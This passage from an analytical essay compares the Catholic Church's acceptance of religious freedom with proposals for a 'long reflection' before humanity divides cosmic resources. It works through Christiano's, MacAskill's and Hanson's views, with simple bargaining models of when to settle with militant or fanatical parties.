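Lefebvre's refusal is hard to blame on ignorance or haste. He knew the papal condemnations well, heard the best arguments against his position and had the rest of his life to reconsider. He also noticed a real problem. If earlier popes had taught with authority that there is no right to religious freedom, and the Church can't contradict such teaching, the council must have made a mistake. The CDF, the Vatican's doctrinal office, answered his formal objections in *Religious Liberty Response to dubia presented by E.E. Mgr Lefebvre*. It acknowledged the declaration's "indisputable novelty" but maintained that the declaration was in harmony with earlier teaching. This was unlikely to satisfy Lefebvre, who thought the two flatly contradicted each other.

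Lefebvre and the bishops who outvoted him were both constrained in their reflection. He would not consider that the nineteenth-century popes might have been wrong. The bishops would not consider that Catholicism might be false, and most of them wanted to avoid saying that the Church had taught an error. Both started from nearly the same commitments and the same texts, but the bishops restored consistency by reinterpreting the condemnations, while Lefebvre did so by rejecting the declaration.

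Murray thought that many opponents objected mainly to the idea that doctrine develops, not to religious freedom itself. If so, more information about religious freedom would not have changed their minds. They disagreed with the majority about how a tradition may be corrected, and each side's rule supported its own conclusion.

### Why the Church changed

Arguments from within the tradition can't explain why the Church accepted religious freedom when it did. Catholics had taught since antiquity that faith must be free. St Augustine believed this but still consented to the use of imperial power against the Donatists, a rival group of Christians. For some 1,500 years, Catholics had accepted the declaration's main religious premise without drawing its conclusion.

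The Church's loss of political power is a more obvious explanation, but only a partial one. By 1965, the popes had long since lost the large territory they once ruled in Italy, and Catholics were a minority in many countries. But the older theory already allowed Catholics to tolerate other religions in places where Catholics were weak. A universal right made a difference mainly where they were strong, as in Spain, where many Catholics thought religious freedom would destroy national unity. In 1967, Franco's government passed a law giving non-Catholics more freedom, which it probably would not have done so soon if the Church had still opposed religious freedom.

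The Church could still have made this change partly to protect its position worldwide. Many Catholics lived under communist governments that persecuted them. Murray warned that if the council denied freedom to atheists, communists might deny it to Catholics "with equal solemnity and considerably more effect". A Church with members in almost every country could sensibly give up its privileges in a few to gain protection in many others.

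Persecution may have changed the bishops' beliefs as well as their incentives. In a 1937 letter to Catholics in Nazi Germany, Pius XI affirmed the right to profess one's faith. After appealing to a right that belongs to every person, Catholics could not easily say later that it had belonged only to them. Murray also thought the brutality of recent history had made people more sensitive to what human dignity requires.

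Pius IX had taught that freedom of worship would corrupt people's morals and make them indifferent to religion. This is partly a factual prediction, and the United States had tested it for well over a century. Catholics there thought that religious freedom had made their Church more vigorous. Immigration from Catholic countries might explain much of this vigour, but the collapse his teaching implied had not happened. Murray told Gaffney that the declaration would not have succeeded without the American bishops, who understood it more readily because they had grown up with religious freedom.

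The most plausible account is that persecution and the American experience gave the bishops reasons to doubt the old theory, John XXIII let them discuss it openly, and Murray showed them how to abandon it while keeping their creed. Nobody can tell how many of them would have voted the same way if the Church had still been powerful across Europe.

### Reasons and circumstances

Forethought uses the Mormon Church's 1890 ban on plural marriage to argue that present moral agreement partly reflects pressure to conform. People who express unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade and cooperate, and they can eventually come to believe what they say in public. Forethought's other examples include countries that abolished slavery under British pressure, and Germany and Japan, which embraced democracy after losing the Second World War.

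The Mormon president could announce a new revelation, so he did not need to show that the ban followed from earlier teaching. The Catholic bishops claimed no new revelation and had to persuade one another from old texts. The concessions also differed. The Mormons gave up one of their own practices in the face of outside objections, while the bishops accepted other people's practices despite objecting to them.

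Both churches responded to circumstances, but some circumstances are also evidence. The experience of American Catholics was evidence about whether religious freedom harms the Church, while the federal government's threats had no bearing on whether God approved of plural marriage. So when circumstances cause a change of mind, we also have to ask whether they gave people a reason to think the new belief was true.

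In her work on the abolition of slavery, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that powerful people who reason about morality by themselves tend to reach conclusions that suit them. They learn more, she argues, when the people they exclude challenge them and when they can see how a different arrangement works in practice. On her account, a long reflection that removed all outside pressure might also remove what corrects people's mistakes. Murray's years of silence illustrate this, because his Church heard less of the best argument against its position while its leaders were free to suppress that argument.

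Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that people tend to extend moral concern to outsiders when they feel safe and prosperous, and to withdraw it when they believe outsiders threaten them. If this is right, even tolerance that people adopted for good reasons could disappear within a decade once they felt threatened.

The Mormons' rejection of polygamy has long outlived the pressure that produced it, so a change that lasts after the pressure ends may still have come from that pressure. It is more informative to see whether people hold a belief when it puts them at a disadvantage. Murray argued for religious freedom when it could only damage his career. It is harder to say the same of bishops who voted for a text that the Pope supported.

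The test for the Church as a whole would be a country where Catholics held secure power, at a time when no Catholics were persecuted abroad. Under the declaration, non-Catholics there would keep their right to religious freedom because it comes from human nature. On Murray's argument, the right would be secure only while people continued to understand their dignity and demand limited government. On Pink's reading, the Church could again ask the state to punish baptized heretics without changing any doctrine. In a 2016 interview quoted by The Immanent Frame, Pope Francis gave a more practical reason for not going back: "Confessional states end badly." A Catholic who expected a new confessional state to end well could accept his judgment of past ones and still support it.

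## A settlement postponed until after reflection

Some people who think about the long-term future want humanity to reflect for at least a century before anyone decides how to divide the resources of other galaxies. The Catholic Church took about that long to go from condemning religious freedom to defending it. But if reflection entrenches the parties instead of moderating them, they may miss their best chance of a deal by waiting.

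### Proposals for waiting

The best-known proposal is the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then spend "centuries (or more)" working out what is valuable, and only then act on its conclusions. The research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, quoted in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, describes a longer wait of perhaps tens of thousands of years before an irreversible step such as spreading to the stars. MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

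Even a very long wait would waste few resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano guesses that each year of delay in settling space loses about a billionth of the value available, so a thousand years would lose about a millionth. The greater danger is what might happen during the wait to the parties and the balance of power between them.

The long reflection leaves open what the future is for, but someone has to stop impatient people from launching spaceships early or seizing power. Whoever can do that for ten thousand years is in effect a world government. *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2021), objects that ordinary life changes the world irreversibly every few decades, so preventing such change for centuries would take extremely intrusive global control. Hanson adds that people who had grown used to a static world might never agree to end it. Some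 defenders of the idea reply that he cares less than they do about whether the future is good by present standards. That may explain why he dislikes the goal, but it doesn't answer his objection to the global control it would require.

MacAskill's more recent proposal is viatopia, a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. He thinks it would probably have a very low risk of extinction or permanent disaster, many flourishing moral views, many futures still open, and thoughtful procedures for major decisions. Power would presumably have to stay fairly widely spread. The proposal leaves open which institutions would keep society in this state.

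Both proposals require totalizing claimants to accept a share from the first day, if only for the time being, because they let many moral views flourish. A believer in a prophecy of total victory could agree to this only as a truce, like the *hudna* Hamas offered Israel, and his neighbours might not trust it.

Christiano himself proposes decoupling deliberation from competition, so that the struggle for money and power continues but doesn't affect what people conclude. In his example, Alice and Bob each have an AI that earns money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. Alice and Bob take their time working out what they want, then tell their AIs how to use whatever influence the AIs have won. How much each person gets therefore depends on competition, even while their values remain open. The AIs hold the power in the meantime, which is safe only if they actually serve their owners.

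Christiano doubts that anyone could completely separate deliberation from competition. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but each could also use the conversation to manipulate the other. If they deliberate apart, they may become enemies. He also admits that competition imposes some discipline, because a community with terrible habits of thought normally loses out to one with better habits. Wei Dai worries more than Christiano about losing this discipline, since good habits of thought may have spread largely through conquest and the fear of conquest. Their rough guesses differ too. Dai thinks bad deliberation could easily reduce the future's potential value by more than half, while Christiano puts the loss at about 20 percent.

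### Four arrangements

Suppose a tolerant group and a militant movement are equally strong, and controlling the whole future is worth 100 to the tolerant group. The group has an even chance of winning a war but would lose 20 to the damage either way, so fighting is worth 30 to it, as in the earlier bargaining examples. If reflection moderates the movement, the two sides can cooperate on something worth 80 to each. If reflection entrenches the movement, it will reject any deal it hasn't already made, and the two sides will fight. The table gives the tolerant group's average result under four arrangements.

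| Arrangement | If reflection moderates the movement | If reflection entrenches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix equal shares now, and let each side reflect within its own | 80 with later trade, 50 without | 50 |
| Defer everything | 80 | 30 |
| Fix a fifth for each side and some basic prohibitions now, and defer the rest | 80 | 30, with a better worst case |
| Give the movement half if it moderates and a tenth if it doesn't | 80 | 90 if it submits, 30 if it fights |

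Deferring everything is a bet that the movement will moderate. If it does, the tolerant group gets 30 more than it would under a permanent equal split that nobody may trade away, and if the movement hardens, the group gets 20 less. The bet is worth taking if the chance of moderation is above 40 percent.

But the parties could still trade after a split. In 2018, MacAskill described the option of dividing the universe equally among ten billion people, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. If that trade can produce everything a later agreement could, fixing shares before reflection works as well as waiting when the movement moderates, and better when it doesn't.

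The 50 in the first row depends on how well the border is defended. A movement that reflects inside its own half and concludes that only total victory counts will want to break the treaty, however sincerely it signed. If the defences give an attack only a 10 percent chance of success, attacking is worth −10 to the movement, so it does better to keep its share, even if it considers that share worthless. With weaker defences, there may be a war anyway, in which case the tolerant group is back to 30.

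The parties' relative strength can also change during a long wait. Forethought points out that groups that save more or have more children may gradually gain control of more of the world without persuading anybody. Religious fundamentalists, for example, tend to have larger families than secular people. A party that expects to fall behind has a reason to fight early, as in Powell's model of war. Deferral also gives parties a reason to change their own values. MacAskill discusses the risk that agents would do this to improve their bargaining position, for example by coming to value suffering so that others would have to make concessions to stop them from causing it.

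Guaranteeing each side a fifth doesn't raise the average result of a war, because it takes as much from the winner as it gives to the loser. It does improve the worst case, since the tolerant group ends up with 0 after a defeat instead of −20. A guaranteed fifth is worth a lot to people with modest wants. With the square-root returns used earlier, it provides 45 percent of the value of having everything. Forethought argues that giving people with easily satisfied values nearly everything they want could take a very small share of cosmic resources, and that we should aim to do so. The basic prohibitions would mainly protect people living under the movement, who aren't counted in the table.

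The last arrangement rewards the movement for moderating. It works well if an entrenched movement would quietly accept a tenth, but a movement with an even chance in a war has little reason to accept that. The reward also makes it harder to tell what the movement has concluded. Like the Libyan prisoners, a movement that would lose four-fifths of its territory by admitting it still wants everything has a strong reason to renounce its aims, whatever it believes. In the ideal form of Christiano's proposal, by contrast, what people receive doesn't depend on how they deliberate, so nobody gains by faking a conclusion.

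### One refuser among five

With more parties, a deferred settlement has more ways to fail. Suppose that five parties would all sign a division today, and that each has a 10 percent chance of coming out of reflection as a refuser, who rejects every division. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one refuser is

1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41.

So even if each party is 90 percent likely to remain willing, there is a 41 percent chance that somebody won't be.

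The chances probably aren't independent, because the parties may read the same arguments or use the same AI adviser. If they all become refusers together or not at all, the chance of at least one refuser is only 10 percent. For a case in between, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that all five adopt a flawed adviser. If they do, each has a 40 percent chance of becoming a refuser, and if they don't, each has a 2.5 percent chance. Each party's overall risk is still 10 percent, but the chance of at least one refuser is 28 percent.

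Correlation therefore makes failure less likely but worse when it happens. The chance that all five parties refuse is 1 in 100,000 if their decisions are independent, about 1 in 500 with the shared adviser, and 1 in 10 if they always change together. Four willing parties might be able to contain one refuser, but if all five refused, there would be no willing party left to contain them.

Parties can also provoke each other. In Weimar Germany, the Nazis and Communists together won 13 percent of the vote in 1928 and 56 percent by 1933, while street violence by each side provoked more from the other. If one party's hardening frightens the rest into hardening too, each party's risk rises above 10 percent, and the 41 percent figure may be too optimistic.

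The argument for settling early also assumes that everybody would sign today. If each party instead has a 20 percent chance of refusing, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one would refuse an early settlement. If reflection halved each party's chance of refusing, this would fall to 41 percent, and waiting would be the better plan. The choice therefore depends on whether reflection would lead more parties to start refusing than to stop.

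### Insuring one's future self

Parties who don't know where reflection will take them could insure themselves, as a homeowner buys fire insurance before she knows whether her house will burn down. Suppose that one of the five will come to hold a view the other four find repugnant, that nobody knows which one, and that the four will then take everything it has. Each party has an 80 percent chance of ending up with a quarter of the resources and a 20 percent chance of ending up with nothing. On average it gets a fifth, which is what a fixed equal division would guarantee.

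A party with square-root returns values the gamble at 0.40 and the certain fifth at 0.45, so it has a reason to fix shares now. Once everyone knows which party is unlucky, the other four no longer have that reason. A pure maximizer would be indifferent between the gamble and the fixed share, but would prefer the fixed share if the alternative included a war. A party with increasing returns would rather gamble.

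Christiano makes a similar point about power. While Alice and Bob don't know whose AI will win, both would like a promise that the winner will treat the loser with respect. But if they talk slowly while their AIs compete at full speed, they may learn the result before they have agreed on anything. He suggests that they could quickly agree to something smaller, such as not looking at the result until they finish negotiating.

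Insurance appeals least to people who think they know what they will believe after reflection. A theocrat who is certain of keeping his faith will feel that he is giving something up to insure other people against losing theirs. He may even want the opposite contract, one that takes away his territory if he stops believing. A comment under *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on people who would create an AI to promote their religion, "not to help me question it or revise it". Such a person may see his future self as a threat to the cause he wants to protect.

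### Bargaining before people are rich

Forethought gives another reason why the timing matters. While people are poorer, ordinary goods may give them most of what they want from a bargain, but those goods can no longer satisfy them once they are very rich.

Suppose a woman gets 100 × ln(x) satisfaction from x units of ordinary wealth, and 1 from each galaxy she controls. If she has 1 unit of wealth today, she would give up a claim to as many as 460 galaxies to raise it to 100. If she already has 100 units when the bargaining starts, she would give up at most 69 galaxies to double her wealth. By then, anyone who wants her galaxies has very little to offer her except other galaxies.

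This reasoning is uncomfortable because she may later feel that the other side bought her galaxies cheaply, before she knew what they were worth. A settlement that many people come to see as a swindle will need stronger enforcement. The method also works only on people whose strongest unmet wants are ordinary. Offering a believer money for a holy hill may just make them angrier, as such offers did in the Israeli and Palestinian experiments, and someone who is already a maximizer wants the galaxies. But if wealth and reflection are going to create more maximizers, a division is easier to reach before they do.

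### Making errors and cruelty permanent

If people agree to a settlement before they have reflected, their mistakes could last forever. If the world's powers had signed a permanent treaty in 1864, Pius IX's negotiators might well have insisted on Catholic states' right to ban public worship by other religions. A century later, the treaty would have bound the Church to a policy that its own bishops rejected.

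The treaty would also settle who counts as a party. Animals can't negotiate, and neither can digital minds that don't exist yet, so the people who signed could divide both among themselves as property. Later trade would help these beings only if somebody with resources cared about them.

Christiano doubts that people could understand how space will be settled well enough to divide it directly. He thinks it might be easier to agree on a process that could respond to surprises. He also leans towards restricting some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible, because he thinks people's ability to lock in a poor view is a main source of avoidable loss.

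The worst consequences would fall on people living under a cruel regime that received permanent territory. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A guaranteed border would rule out invasion, and advanced AI might let a dictator crush every rebellion and live indefinitely. David Althaus and his co-authors warn in their LessWrong essay on ideological fanaticism that fanatics who controlled even 1 percent of the accessible universe could cause astronomical suffering. The equal split scores 50 in the table because the score counts only what the tolerant group gets. Someone who also counted the victims might think the split worse than a war.

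Deferral would not free these people either, since the regime would presumably keep its existing territory during the reflection. But deferral would at least avoid promising the regime that territory forever.

### Whether to admit fanatics

Someone also has to decide who takes part in the reflection. Giving every living person an equal say is the obvious starting point, and Althaus and his co-authors agree that it is fair and democratic. A wide range of views gives people a better chance of finding moral truths, if there are any, or principles that many can accept if there are not. Even if only a minority reaches the best view, that minority may be able to trade with the rest.

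Althaus and his co-authors doubt that these reasons extend to fanatics. People who want to lock in their beliefs and eliminate dissent make discovery less likely, and people who regard compromise as treason won't trade. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* raises the same worry about malevolent people, such as sadists who approve of their own sadism. A selfish person who harms others as a side effect might accept payment to use a less harmful method, but such a deal is much harder to make with someone who wants the suffering for its own sake.

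The parties can't use the reflection to decide whether to admit fanatics, because they have to know who is taking part before it begins. Fanatics who can vote on the question will presumably vote to admit themselves, and if they can't vote, someone has already excluded them.

Exclusion may cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. On the earlier figures, a group with an even chance of winning a war expects 0.30 from fighting, but it gets nothing from peace if it has no share. Only a group too weak to win would accept exclusion, and such a group is also the least dangerous to include.

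The label "fanatic" is also easy to abuse, as when opponents of abolition applied it to abolitionists. Nobody can say exactly where fanaticism begins, so a government that wanted a larger share could define it to include its rivals.

Althaus and his co-authors recognise part of this problem. They say that trying to disempower fanatics at any cost would risk conflict, and that a framework could include many voices while limiting which outcomes it permits. They suggest something like an intergalactic constitution, whose most important provision would plausibly be a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being.

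A ban on conduct has the advantage that nobody has to judge whether a person is a fanatic. It also rules out only a narrow range of futures and leaves each party free to follow its creed in most other respects. Even believers in hell could sign it, since Christian and Islamic teaching leaves damnation to God. But some of the people who told researchers they wanted someone to create hell might refuse, and a ruler who tortures prisoners would object to inspectors.

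Enforcing the ban would mean inspecting every territory, including any computers that might be running digital minds, and intervening where necessary. An authority that could do this would be close to the world government that worries Hanson. Rival movements would also have strong reason to try to capture it.

Once there is a list of prohibitions, people will want to add to it. Forethought warns that, under majority rule, most people could ban things they don't especially value but a minority values highly. An exclusivist might propose banning false worship, and people with common-sense values might propose banning galaxies of mindless bliss. Requiring nearly everyone's consent for each prohibition would keep the list short, but it might also let a few cruel regimes block the ban on extreme suffering.
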